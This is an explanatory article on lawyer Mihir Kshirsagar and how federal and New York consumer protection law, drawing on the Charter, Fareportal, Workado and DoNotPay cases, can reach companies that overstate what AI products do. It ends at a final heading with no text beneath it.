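# Mihir Kshirsagar on Using Consumer Protection Law to Hold AI Companies Accountable

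## Who Kshirsagar is and the law he relies on

Mihir Kshirsagar is a lawyer who runs the technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He argues that existing bans on unfair and deceptive business practices can cover harms from artificial intelligence (AI) products, especially harm caused by companies exaggerating what their products do. If he is right, government lawyers can already act against these companies under laws that don't mention AI.

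The federal ban in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Each state also has its own consumer protection law, and the main enforcer is the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Kshirsagar practised this law on the state side.

### Litigator, then clinic director

Kshirsagar worked in the New York Attorney General's office from 2016 to 2019. According to his Competition Policy International author biography, he was lead trial counsel in the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology and won one of the largest consumer payouts in the state's history.

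He has also worked against the states. In *Why Regulation of Dark Patterns Is Here to Stay* (2022), Kshirsagar disclosed that he had acted for American Express when a group of states sued it over its anti-steering rules, which kept merchants from nudging customers at checkout toward cheaper ways to pay. The states lost at the Supreme Court, which found that they had not properly accounted for the rules' benefits to consumers. Kshirsagar still describes the rules with some sympathy, as a private company's attempt to protect its customers from manipulation. The case concerned competition, not deception, but the experience is relevant because the federal test for unfairness requires a similar weighing of harm against benefit.

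His clinic at Princeton does for technologists roughly what a law school clinic does for law students. CITP describes the clinic's output as nonpartisan research and commentary for policymakers, companies, journalists and the public. In late 2019 the clinic held a day-long roundtable with the FTC on dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive users or exploit mental shortcuts to lead them into choices they might not otherwise make. The clinic also files comments with government agencies, which Kshirsagar usually signs with others. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan joined him on submissions about national AI research in September 2021 and March 2022, and Solon Barocas also signed the second. Eight people, including Kshirsagar, signed a November 2022 filing on commercial surveillance. In September 2024 he wrote comments to the US Artificial Intelligence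 Safety Institute with Kapoor, Narayanan and Benedikt Ströbl.

Kshirsagar's Princeton page, *Mihir Kshirsagar*, lists questions he works on, including how to protect consumers from exploitation by online services and how to promote responsible use of machine learning. The page also carries the motto "Don't let the perfect be the enemy of the good," which seems to fit his preference for using an old statute over waiting for an ideal new one.

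Kshirsagar wrote the 2022 article on dark patterns alone. It does not discuss AI, but its legal reasoning also applies there. Businesses had complained that the term "dark pattern" was too vague to regulate. Kshirsagar conceded that enforcers would have trouble drawing the line between persuasion and coercion, but replied that they already draw similar lines for unfair and deceptive practices. He thought guidelines and settlements could give honest companies the clarity they need.

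### Deception under Section 5

Congress deliberately wrote the statute in general terms. Its 1914 conference report called defining every unfair practice "an endless task". In 1938 Congress added the present ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", again without listing them. The FTC and the courts worked out what the terms meant case by case, and in the early 1980s the agency summarised the results in policy statements. These remain the clearest guide to what a government lawyer has to show.

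The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a letter to a House committee chairman, over the dissent of two commissioners.

Deception requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A shop meets this element if it advertises a cheap television it does not intend to sell, in order to draw people in and sell them a more expensive one, even if everything it says about the television is true. Implied claims count too. Selling a product implies that it is fit for the purposes people buy it for, and if it is not, the FTC treats the sale as deceptive. This may be the most useful sentence in the letter for challenging AI products that do not do their job.

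The enforcer then considers how the practice would affect a consumer acting reasonably. A baker in Ohio does not deceive consumers by selling "Danish pastry", even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. The standard depends on the audience. The FTC judges an advertisement that offers the terminally ill a cure by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, and a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

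The FTC generally does not pursue "puffery", exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. But when one company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, the commissioners disagreed, because the phrase appeared alongside other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

Lastly, the point must be material, which means likely to affect what consumers choose or do. A false claim about how long a car battery lasts, for example, is material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and information about a product's purpose, safety, efficacy or cost generally qualifies.

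Intent to deceive is not an element of deception under Section 5. Because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead, a company can violate the law by making over-optimistic marketing claims in good faith, and the FTC does not have to show that a claim actually misled a customer. Intent can still serve as evidence. For example, if a seller knew that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material.

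### Unfairness under Section 5

The FTC can treat a practice as unlawful even if nobody has said anything misleading. Its unfairness statement, a letter to two senators in December 1980, limits this power to injuries that pass three tests.

The injury must be substantial, which usually means financial loss. Health and safety risks can also qualify, as when a company distributed free razor blades in a way that could put them in the hands of small children. A small harm to each of a large number of people is enough. Offense to someone's tastes does not count, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either.

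A practice is unfair only if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. A seller who leaves out complex technical data makes products harder to compare but may be able to charge less, and the FTC has to weigh both effects. It also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

Consumers must also have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury. In the classic case, a furnace company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. The commissioners thought hiring experts to test products first was too expensive to expect of individual buyers, though they acknowledged that it would in theory let people avoid nearly any bad product.

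The tests are narrow because the FTC once went further. In the 1970s it used unfairness to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, which an FTC speech on the history of the doctrine calls a misuse that caused consternation in Congress. The FTC's 1980 letter put consumer injury first, and Congress wrote the cost-benefit test into the statute in 1994. For much of that decade the agency hardly used unfairness, before taking it up again. Anyone who wants to extend unfairness to new technology has to take this history into account.

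### The evidence a company must already hold

The doctrine of substantiation requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reaffirmed this requirement in a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision. The reasoning is that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a company that lacks those grounds has misled people even if the product works.

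An advertisement that promises "tests prove" commits the company to having the tests. Where the advertisement promises no particular level of proof, the amount depends on several factors:

- the type of claim and the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false, and the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

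Proof found afterwards does not undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek.

This makes an enforcer's job much easier when the product is hard to inspect from outside. To prove that a claim is false, a government lawyer needs to know how the product performs. But the lawyer can prove that it was unsubstantiated from the company's own file, sometimes just by showing that the file contains no evidence for it.

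### The FTC's trouble with refunds

The FTC can win a case under Section 5 without getting anyone's money back. For decades it sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of its Act, which provides for injunctions, and many courts also ordered refunds. On 22 April 2021, the Supreme Court ended these refund orders by ruling unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise them. A trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, who ran payday lending businesses, to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

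The FTC has another route, but it is slow. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that for a first violation of Section 5, the FTC must complete a proceeding before an administrative law judge and obtain a final cease-and-desist order. It must then file a second case in federal court within three years of the violation, and show there that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

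That last requirement makes it much harder for the FTC to win refunds from a company that misled its customers innocently. The company has still broken the law under the deception test, and the FTC can still get an injunction against it. The decision also still lets the agency seek money from companies that violate an existing order or certain FTC rules, and under some other statutes, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

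### What New York adds

State attorneys general do not depend on Section 13(b). Frankel, Chandler and colleagues (2026) note in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* that attorneys general can also demand documents and compel testimony before filing any lawsuit. Their law firm, Benesch, advises companies on this legal risk, so they have some reason to make it sound alarming, but New York's statutes do spell out these powers.

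Section 349 of the General Business Law is New York's basic ban on deceptive practices. The text in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) lets the attorney general issue subpoenas, ask a court to stop the practice, and obtain restitution of money the company gained by it. The attorney general can obtain restitution without showing that the company acted wilfully or dishonestly. Wilfulness matters only when a private plaintiff asks for extra damages. A company's one complete defence is that the practice complies with the federal rules that govern it.

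The New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) allows additional penalties, ordinarily of up to $5,000 per violation. If a court treated 10,000 sales as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $50 million.

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law applies to businesses that engage in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The statute, as published in Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025), defines "fraud" to include any deception, misrepresentation or concealment, and "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person. Because the section also covers illegal acts, the attorney general can use it to pursue violations of other laws. The court can order damages as well as restitution. Instead of suing, the attorney general can accept a company's written promise to stop, and breaking that promise later counts as initial proof that the company broke the law.

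Throughout Kshirsagar's years in the office, section 349 covered only deception. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, added unfair and abusive practices, effective 17 February 2026. The attorney general's office said the change would bring New York into line with many other states, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). "Unfair" follows the federal test. A practice is "abusive" if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of that person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the seller. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026) reports that the attorney general's examples include hidden fees, steering borrowers into costlier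 loans, and taking advantage of people with limited English.

The final Act is narrower than the bill Hochul first signed. A follow-up statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed a clause that would have let the attorney general sue over conduct not directed at consumers. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), and it applies from the same day as the Act. Only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices, while private plaintiffs must still show deception. The requirement that conduct be directed at consumers could matter for AI, since companies sell much of it to other companies. A private dispute between two firms over disappointing software would probably still fall outside section 349.

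States can also pool their cases. In one that Kshirsagar cites, a group of states accused Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, of hiding its free tax-filing service from people entitled to use it. Intuit settled in 2022 for $141 million, to be shared among 4.4 million customers. That is about $32 each, too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. The states recovered the money a year after the FTC lost its own direct route to refunds. All of this depends on Congress not preempting, or overriding, state law.

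## What his state enforcement background contributes

In New York, Kshirsagar worked on the state's case against the internet provider Charter Communications, which raised preemption as one of its main defences. The state accused Charter of selling speeds it knew customers would not get, and the company settled in December 2018 for $174.2 million. This is probably the case in his record closest to a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about an AI product, because the dispute was about whether a complicated technology performed as advertised.

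Kshirsagar's biography on the website of Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre, does not name the case in which he won one of the state's largest consumer payouts. It was very likely Charter. His name is on an early court filing in that case, the New York Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Remand* (2017), and Tassin (2017) lists him among the state's lawyers. He was still at the Attorney General's office when the case settled, and the office called the settlement a record. The title "lead trial counsel" comes from his biography. The filing does not identify a lead role for him. It lists him as one of several assistant attorneys general, and his colleague Aaron Chase signed it.

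### What New York accused Charter of

Charter acquired Time Warner Cable in 2016, and with it the largest home internet business in the state, serving more than 2.5 million households. Its plans ranged from 20 to 300 megabits per second (Mbps), and faster plans cost more. Its advertisements promised these speeds "consistently" and "without slowdowns", over both wifi and wired connections.

New York sued the company on 1 February 2017. According to GigaLaw's *Cable Customers 'Short-Changed' on Internet Speed, Lawsuit Says* (2017), state officials had spent 16 months reviewing the company's internal communications and hundreds of thousands of subscriber speed tests. The International Business Times reported that the company's fastest plan, sold as 300 Mbps, delivered an average of 85 Mbps.

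The state relied on three tests. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadband, used one for its annual report. Charter used another to monitor its own network and recommended the third to its customers. The state alleged that all three showed the company consistently falling short.

It also explained that Charter had leased out old modems that could not handle the speeds people were paying for, let its network become congested, and told customers that wifi would be as fast as a cable. As of February 2016, Charter was still charging more than 185,000 New Yorkers $10 a month for modems that were, in its own words, "not capable of supporting the service levels paid for", according to BTPM (2017). The state's filing describes executives turning down their engineers' pleas to fix the problems, for financial reasons. The state also alleged that Charter let its connections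 to Netflix and other services clog up while advertising "no buffering".

Charter replied that the advertisements dated from before the merger, and that an FCC report had rated it among the best broadband providers.

### The defence that federal rules came first

Charter first moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal communications law barred state lawsuits of this kind. Kshirsagar's name is on the state's response, which cited a clause in which Congress had preserved existing state remedies. The response also cited an earlier appeals court decision that the same federal law did not displace New York claims over AT&T's practice of rounding up the length of phone calls. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in April 2017. State attorneys general (2018) later quoted her ruling to the FCC as evidence that the law was settled.

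Back in state court, Charter made a narrower argument. The FCC required broadband providers to publish accurate speed information, and they could comply by reporting their average peak-hour speeds from the FCC's own testing programme. Charter said its results in that programme met or exceeded its advertised speeds. It accused the attorney general of taking statements that "the FCC defines as truthful" and trying to make them false under state law, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Charter In False Advertising Suit* reported.

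In *People v Charter Communications, Inc*, the trial judge, O. Peter Sherwood (2018), rejected this argument. The federal rule covered official disclosures, but New York was suing over what Charter told people on television and by mail. The FCC had said that a provider could not excuse an inaccurate advertisement by pointing to an accurate disclosure elsewhere. At various times, the FCC programme had also not fully measured the 100, 200 and 300 Mbps plans, where the state alleged some of the worst problems.

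Charter also asked the judge to wait for the FCC, arguing that the case raised complex engineering questions. Sherwood thought that deciding whether a company had deceived its customers was ordinary work for a court.

### "Up to" and "no buffering"

Charter had advertised speeds of "up to" a given number and argued that this promised only a maximum. Sherwood disagreed, saying that "up to" was no defence if the company's own decisions put a speed out of reach, as the state alleged. He cited a credit card company that had advertised limits of "up to" $2,500 and often gave people less than $400. He also cited 2012 FTC settlements with window companies that claimed savings of "up to" some percentage. The FTC required them to have evidence that all or almost all customers were likely to save that much.

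Federal courts had dismissed a private lawsuit against Time Warner Cable over a promise of "up to 3 times the speed" of a competing type of connection. But Sherwood distinguished that case because the customers had complained about only a few applications, while New York was complaining about the whole service.

Charter also argued that its promises were puffery. This might have worked for "blazing fast" on its own. But Sherwood held that a claim is not puffery if common testing methods can easily prove it true or false, as they could for "no lag" and "no buffering". Charter had conceded that lag can be measured in milliseconds.

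In June 2018, five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department unanimously upheld the trial judge's decision in *Matter of People v Charter Communications, Inc* (2018). These rulings only allowed the case to proceed, at a stage when judges assume the allegations are true. The appeals court left open whether Charter had consistently delivered the advertised speeds and which of its advertisements were puffery. Charter settled six months later, before any court had answered those questions.

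Charter also attacked the investigation itself, alleging that Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had advised the attorney general's office on the case, had formed a "cabal" with people from Google and elsewhere. The office dismissed this as an "imagined conspiracy", according to the ABA Journal's *Was law prof part of a lawsuit-plotting 'cabal'?* Government lawyers who bring in outside experts for AI cases can probably expect similar attacks.

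### What the settlement paid for

Of the $174.2 million Charter settlement, $62.5 million was refunds of $75 to $150 each to more than 700,000 subscribers, according to The Post-Journal's *State AG Announces Record Settlement With Charter* (2018). The rest was free streaming services and premium channels for about 2.2 million subscribers. The state valued these at retail prices, but they presumably cost Charter much less.

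The settlement also applied the substantiation requirement to Charter, which had to back up its advertised speeds with regular speed tests and describe them as "wired." John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had filed a brief in the case, said that states are essential where the federal government "cannot or will not" protect consumers.

### Fareportal's invented numbers

Fareportal, which runs the travel websites CheapOair and OneTravel, settled with New York for $2.6 million in March 2022. Kshirsagar, who had left the office by then, went through his former colleagues' findings in CITP's *Holding Purveyors of "Dark Patterns" for Online Travel Bookings Accountable*.

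Fareportal had been creating false urgency since at least 2017, according to Venable's *New York Attorney General Secures $2.6 Million from Fareportal* (2022). It did this partly by showing customers numbers that it had made up:

| What the customer saw | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| Tickets left at this price | The number of tickets the customer had searched for, plus one |
| People looking at this flight | A random number from 28 to 45 |
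| Share of hotel rooms already reserved | A made-up percentage that depended on the check-in date: 41–70% if it was 16 to 30 days away, 81–99% if it was less than a week away |
| People viewing hotels in the area | The nightly rate of the fifth hotel in the results, dollars minus cents |

Someone searching for one ticket from Philadelphia to Chicago would read that only two were left, and someone searching for two would read that only three were left. The app calculated how many people were viewing hotels in the area by subtracting the cents from the dollars in the fifth hotel's nightly rate, so a rate of $255.63 produced 192 viewers.

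The site also ran a countdown timer unrelated to ticket availability. It showed crossed-out higher prices that it had mostly never charged, and hid its service fees inside the "Base Price". Fareportal explained the crossed-out prices in a small pop-up, but the attorney general's office did not accept that this corrected the false impression of a discount.

A suspicious customer could have caught the ticket trick by searching for one seat, then two, then three. The hotel formula would have been much harder to work out from outside. An attorney general's power to demand documents and testimony helps in cases like that.

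Kshirsagar concluded that shoppers struggle to spot or avoid such tricks, and that competing travel sites have an incentive to copy them. He called for further "regulatory intervention" but didn't specify whether he meant new rules or more cases like this one. He also asked researchers, consumer advocates and "design whistleblowers" to help expose the practices. CITP researchers had already shown how common dark patterns were on shopping websites, and he said the New York investigation built on their work.

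### Why he expects the tricks to continue

In his 2022 article on dark patterns, Kshirsagar used the Fareportal case to argue that regulators can apply old bans on deception to new interfaces. He expected this kind of enforcement to continue, because he saw little sign that the market would fix the problem.

Companies make money by hiding true costs and making it harder to switch to a competitor. They can also quickly test designs on many users, and if they measure only clicks, they may end up with a manipulative design that nobody intended. Kshirsagar added that online customers don't stay long, so companies have less reason to earn their loyalty. He gave no evidence for this last point, and the published article still has the placeholder "X percent of customers switch every y years" where the figure should be.

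Customers sometimes learn to recognise the tricks, but they may then distrust honest businesses too. A competitor could in principle win them over by advertising its clear prices, but Kshirsagar thought this was rare because most sellers in many online markets end up using similar tactics.

He used the Intuit case to answer another defence, that the customer chose to pay. TurboTax let people choose between products only after they had spent considerable time entering their tax information, when few would want to start again somewhere else. Kshirsagar agreed with the states that this was a "false choice". On this reasoning, a company cannot defend a design just by showing that the customer clicked "yes", because it also matters when the company offered the choice.

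He advised enforcers to collect evidence that people were actually confused. The deception test doesn't require this, but he expected companies to raise free speech defences and thought such evidence would be pivotal in showing that a regulation was a proportionate response.

### Is "dark pattern" too vague?

Businesses complained that without a clear standard, rules against dark patterns could also cover legitimate persuasion. Kshirsagar was counting on settlements and guidelines to clarify the difference.

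The complaint barely applies to most of what Fareportal did. Presenting a random number as a count of real people is deceptive whatever anyone calls it. Kelley Drye's *Fareportal to Pay $2.6 Million Over Dark Patterns*, a law firm commentary, described "dark patterns" as "arguably a new name" for practices that had been around for a while. That supports his view that the old law fits, but it also suggests that enforcers could do without the new term.

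But one of New York's charges is harder to defend against the vagueness complaint. Fareportal would not let customers finish booking until they had accepted or declined a policy to "protect the cost of" their trip. Researchers call this "confirmshaming" because the wording makes people feel foolish for saying no. The wording pressures customers but is not obviously false, and New York's main consumer statute covered only deception at the time. The state's newer ban on unfair and abusive practices may be a better fit.

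A settlement doesn't help much with a case like this, because the parties negotiate it and no judge has to say which practices broke the law. Businesses can learn more from the Charter rulings, in which judges explained why "up to" and "no buffering" could be deceptive.

Guidelines can cover practices that no one has taken to court. The FTC was updating its 2013 guidelines on disclosures in online advertising when Kshirsagar wrote his article. He reported on CITP's blog that his clinic and the researcher Jennifer King had brought together academics from several fields to recommend changes to address dark patterns.

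### What carries over to AI

The Charter case suggests that one way to sue over an exaggerated AI product is to measure what it does and compare the result with the advertising. In their 2021 submission on national AI research, Kshirsagar, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that public research infrastructure should support independent tests of companies' performance claims. Connecting this proposal to Charter is an inference, and Kshirsagar's dark patterns article does not mention the case.

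If courts applied Sherwood's reasoning to AI, a company could be challenged for claiming that a system is "95% accurate", because that claim can be tested. Calling the system "revolutionary" would, on its own, probably be puffery. Companies would also find it harder to argue that their technology is too complicated for a judge to understand.

Proving a case against an AI company could be harder, though. Internet speed has a standard unit, and the FCC was already measuring it. If a company says its software picks better employees, the two sides first have to agree on what "better" means and how long to wait before checking. New York reduced this problem in the Charter case by including tests that Charter itself used or recommended. A lawyer suing an AI company could start with the company's own evaluations.

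The Fareportal case shows the value of examining how a company built its product. Kshirsagar does not apply this to AI in either the Fareportal post or the dark patterns article, so this link is also an inference. Once investigators knew Fareportal's formula for hotel viewers, they knew the number was fake. But they might learn little from reading a machine learning system's code, because its developers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer. Records of what the company knew, such as pre-launch test results or warnings from engineers like the ones Charter's executives turned down, could be more useful.

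## His case against exaggerated AI claims

A search found no article, interview or testimony in which Kshirsagar says outright that existing consumer law covers AI. His biographies at Tech Policy Press and Lawfare mention his past as a consumer protection litigator and his research on digital markets, but not AI. His recent posts about AI on CITP's blog discuss the economics of chips and infrastructure, and how AI could serve the public interest.

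Readers therefore have to piece together his position, mainly from documents he signed with others in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In the 2021 and 2023 documents, the signatories made the factual argument that companies sell AI products that do not work as promised, and that outsiders should be able to check. The legal claim, that such a promise can break consumer protection law, is an inference from his career and his work on dark patterns.

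### "AI snake oil"

In 2021 a federal task force planning the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, asked the public for advice. In *National AI Research Infrastructure Needs to Support Independent Evaluation of Performance Claims*, Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan (2021) recommended public infrastructure for testing whether AI performs as claimed.

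They were worried about "AI snake oil", by which they meant promoting an AI product "that cannot work as promised". They thought the problem was widespread in industry, and they also criticized scientists. Research that used AI often came with overly optimistic claims, and other researchers could not reproduce the results.

Snake oil in this sense is harder to prove than deception. A critic has to rule out every way a product might work to show that it cannot, while an enforcer only has to show that the claim was misleading or unsupported. A company can therefore break the law by advertising a product that works moderately well as excellent.

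The three asked for testing facilities rather than lawsuits, but an independent test could also help an enforcer, as the speed tests did in New York's case against Charter.

### The 2022 comment to the FTC

The clinic's next relevant filing went to the FTC, which enforces Section 5. In a notice on commercial surveillance, the FTC (2022) asked whether it should write new rules against unfair or deceptive ways of collecting, using and selling consumer data. In Question 56, as quoted by NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, the FTC asked whether firms should have to "evaluate and certify" that their automated decisions met clear standards of accuracy, validity and reliability. It also asked whether the FTC or an outside body should set those standards.

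Kshirsagar signed the clinic's comment with Nia Brazzell, Jordan Brensinger, Shaanon Cohney, Kapoor, Katrina Ligett, Jonathan Mayer and Narayanan. CITP lists the title and signatories but does not summarise the argument, so the listing does not show what Kshirsagar thinks Section 5 requires of automated systems.

Other people's comments can't fill that gap. *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl and Bernstein 2022), written for the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged the FTC to declare it unfair and deceptive to use an automated system without first showing that it works. That would fit well with the clinic's other work, but it is EPIC's position, not Kshirsagar's.

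The FTC received more than 1,200 responses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Record Set*, an overview of 70 of them, found that commenters disagreed most about whether the agency had the authority to write such rules. Some advocacy groups and academics argued that Congress had kept Section 5 flexible to cover new business practices. Trade associations and several Republican senators replied that a rule affecting so much of the economy needed clear permission from Congress.

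That dispute was about rules for whole industries, so it does not cast much doubt on the FTC's power to sue one company over one false claim. But a rule could have given the agency a way to seek money despite its loss at the Supreme Court.

### Does the system do its job?

In June 2023 Kshirsagar and eight others wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. The other signatories were Archana Ahlawat, Justin Curl, Kapoor, Aleksandra Korolova, Surya Mattu, Jakob Mökander, Narayanan and Matthew Salganik. The group argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) that many existing assessments looked for bias and unfairness, and that it was equally important to ask whether a system was fit for purpose.

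They were especially concerned about predictive optimization, which means making automated decisions about individuals based on predictions of their future outcomes. Organisations already used it in criminal justice and child welfare. For example, a court might use it to decide whom to release before trial, or an agency to decide which families to investigate.

Vendors sell these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, but the signatories pointed to severe flaws described in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), a paper by Angelina Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan. The paper lists questions that developers should answer before anyone uses their tool, and argues that developers bear the burden of justifying it. Substantiation likewise requires companies to support their advertising claims.

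The comment also cited *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), a paper on an experiment led by Salganik. He and his colleagues gave 160 teams detailed data about children and their families and asked them to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables.

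A developer can miss such poor performance because of data leakage, or testing a model on data it learned from. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on 10,000 old applications and then tests it on 1,000 of the same ones. The model may score well by memorizing them, and the company learns little about how it will judge new applicants. The signatories said leakage had affected hundreds of papers across dozens of disciplines. Large language models can have the same problem if their training data includes the tests later used to evaluate them.

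Researchers often make this mistake honestly, and so could a company, but good faith would not make the resulting advertisement lawful.

The signatories also wanted outsiders to have better access to AI systems. Researchers can study a system by collecting its outputs, but they may struggle to get a representative sample or to separate the system's effects from other causes. Closer study requires the training data, the code, the model's internal settings and the objective its developers chose, which companies rarely release. The signatories proposed an "inspectability API", a technical channel for researchers to query a system. Certifying the researchers would reduce the risk that they copied the system or learned personal information. The signatories also wanted users to be able to export their own data and get help understanding decisions about them.

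The comment asks the NTIA to support a body that would set sector-specific standards for AI audits, much as accounting bodies do for financial audits. It also suggests that governments require outside assessments of the AI they buy. It does not discuss the inside access that state attorneys general already have through subpoenas.

These proposals are for new standards and institutions, and the signatories never cited the FTC Act. They did mention legal compliance when they described a scheme Mökander had developed with others for auditing large language models. Auditors would examine the company's governance, the model, and the products built on it. For each product, they would first check whether it was legal.

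### How a test becomes evidence

The tests in the 2023 comment could still supply much of what a deception case needs. The signatories' phrase "fit for purpose" echoes the FTC's 1983 letter on deception, under which selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. The signatories did not cite the letter, so the connection is an inference. Even so, if a system fails a sound test of fitness, an enforcer has evidence that the seller's implied claim was false.

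Enforcers can also use a faulty test against a company. If a company measured its advertised accuracy with a test affected by data leakage, the company may have lacked a reasonable basis for the claim.

Legal risk may discourage companies from testing at all. Google made a similar point about fairness audits in the 2022 FTC proceeding. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Google suggested legal safe harbours would free companies from the fear that "looking too closely at their systems could expose them to legal liability". Requiring companies to substantiate their claims reduces this problem for advertised performance, because a company that avoids testing loses its basis for making the claim, though it can still make a vaguer one.

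### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*.

In 1,000 texts, a tool that is 98% accurate makes 20 mistakes. At 53%, it makes 470. Tossing a coin would produce about 500.

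A small test can expose a gap this wide. Out of 100 texts, a tool as accurate as advertised should get about 2 wrong, while the one the FTC described would get about 47 wrong. Smaller exaggerations are harder to prove. A tool that was 95% accurate would get about 5 wrong out of 100, but a tool that was 98% accurate would do at least that badly about one time in 20 by chance. An enforcer would want a bigger sample before suing over that difference.

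The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing, although Workado said it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. This is a problem of fitness for purpose. Even if the tool had been 98% accurate on academic papers, a customer who read the advertisement could reasonably have expected the same accuracy on a blog post.

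A reasonable customer would probably assume that "98 percent" was a measurement. Customers would have trouble discovering that the figure was wrong, because people buy a detector when they do not know who wrote something. They could try the detector on texts whose authors they knew, but few would try enough of them to estimate its accuracy. Workado could not easily have called the number puffery, because it was easy to test, like Charter's "no buffering".

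The claim was also material, since accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector.

Workado settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. The proposed order in effect applied the substantiation requirement to Workado by name. It barred the company from making claims about how well its products work unless it had "competent and reliable evidence" when it made them.

Deception law helps the people who bought the tool, but it is less suited to protecting others the tool might harm. When a teacher relies on a faulty detector and wrongly accuses a student of cheating, for example, the student never saw the detector's advertisement. Predictive optimization raises the same problem, because vendors make their promises to courts and employers, while the mistakes harm defendants and job applicants.

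Unfairness may suit these cases better because the person harmed often cannot reasonably avoid the injury. EPIC (2025) supported the Workado settlement but urged the FTC to identify such practices as unfair too.

### Claims without a number

DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features.

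"Robot lawyer" is less precise than "98 percent", but it can still imply a testable comparison. For example, experts could grade legal documents without knowing whether DoNotPay or a lawyer had written them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that state attorneys general are increasingly scrutinising AI products sold as substitutes for human professionals, especially in work that requires a state licence. The attorneys general are relying on their general consumer protection laws, the approach Kshirsagar's background would suggest.

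A case is harder to bring when the claim is only implied. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which steering an AI model away from a correct answer without telling users could count as deception. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the agency reasoned that AI companies had spent years marketing their products, explicitly and implicitly, as giving the most reliable answer possible within technical and resource limits.

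Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, objected that much of this marketing was puffery. He also argued that the FTC had not defined "accuracy" and had presumed what consumers expected without the evidence that implied claims require.

These objections would have little force against the Workado case, because Workado itself supplied the number and every text in the test had a right answer. The objections would be more serious if an enforcer sued over the implied claim that a general chatbot was fit for purpose, because people use chatbots for so many purposes. The enforcer would probably have to choose one, such as checking tax forms, and show that the company had led customers to expect good results for that use.

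ACT, a technology trade group that also commented on the proposal, accepted that the existing deception test can cover false claims about AI accuracy and performance. But it described the conduct it wanted the FTC to pursue as "knowingly" marketing a materially different product. Section 5 does not require knowledge. If the FTC limited itself to knowing violations, it would have to ignore companies that believed their inflated test scores.

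### Why better AI does not settle the question

AI is far more capable than it was in 2021, and some products that would have been snake oil at that time now work. A company selling an AI legal assistant today may have good evidence for claims that DoNotPay could not support. The legal question is still whether the company had enough evidence for its claim about this product when it made the claim.

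General progress in AI is weak evidence about how well a particular product works. The seller may be using an old or cheap model, or may have adapted a good one badly. Better AI can also make some products less effective. As language models produce more humanlike text, a detector built for earlier models may miss more of it.

Some predictions may remain difficult no matter how good the software becomes. The teams in Salganik's experiment had a lot of information about each family and still predicted poorly. If the records leave out what determines a child's future, a more powerful model cannot make up for the missing information.

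Companies also need current evidence whenever they advertise a claim. If a company advertises 98% accuracy in January without testing, that advertisement is unsubstantiated even if an upgrade makes the figure true in June. A sound test in January, in turn, may not support the same advertisement in June if the company has since replaced the model. Because the FTC considers the cost of evidence, a company could reasonably argue for a lighter check after a minor update, but it would have a harder time defending an accuracy figure measured on a different model.

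## Whether existing law is enough

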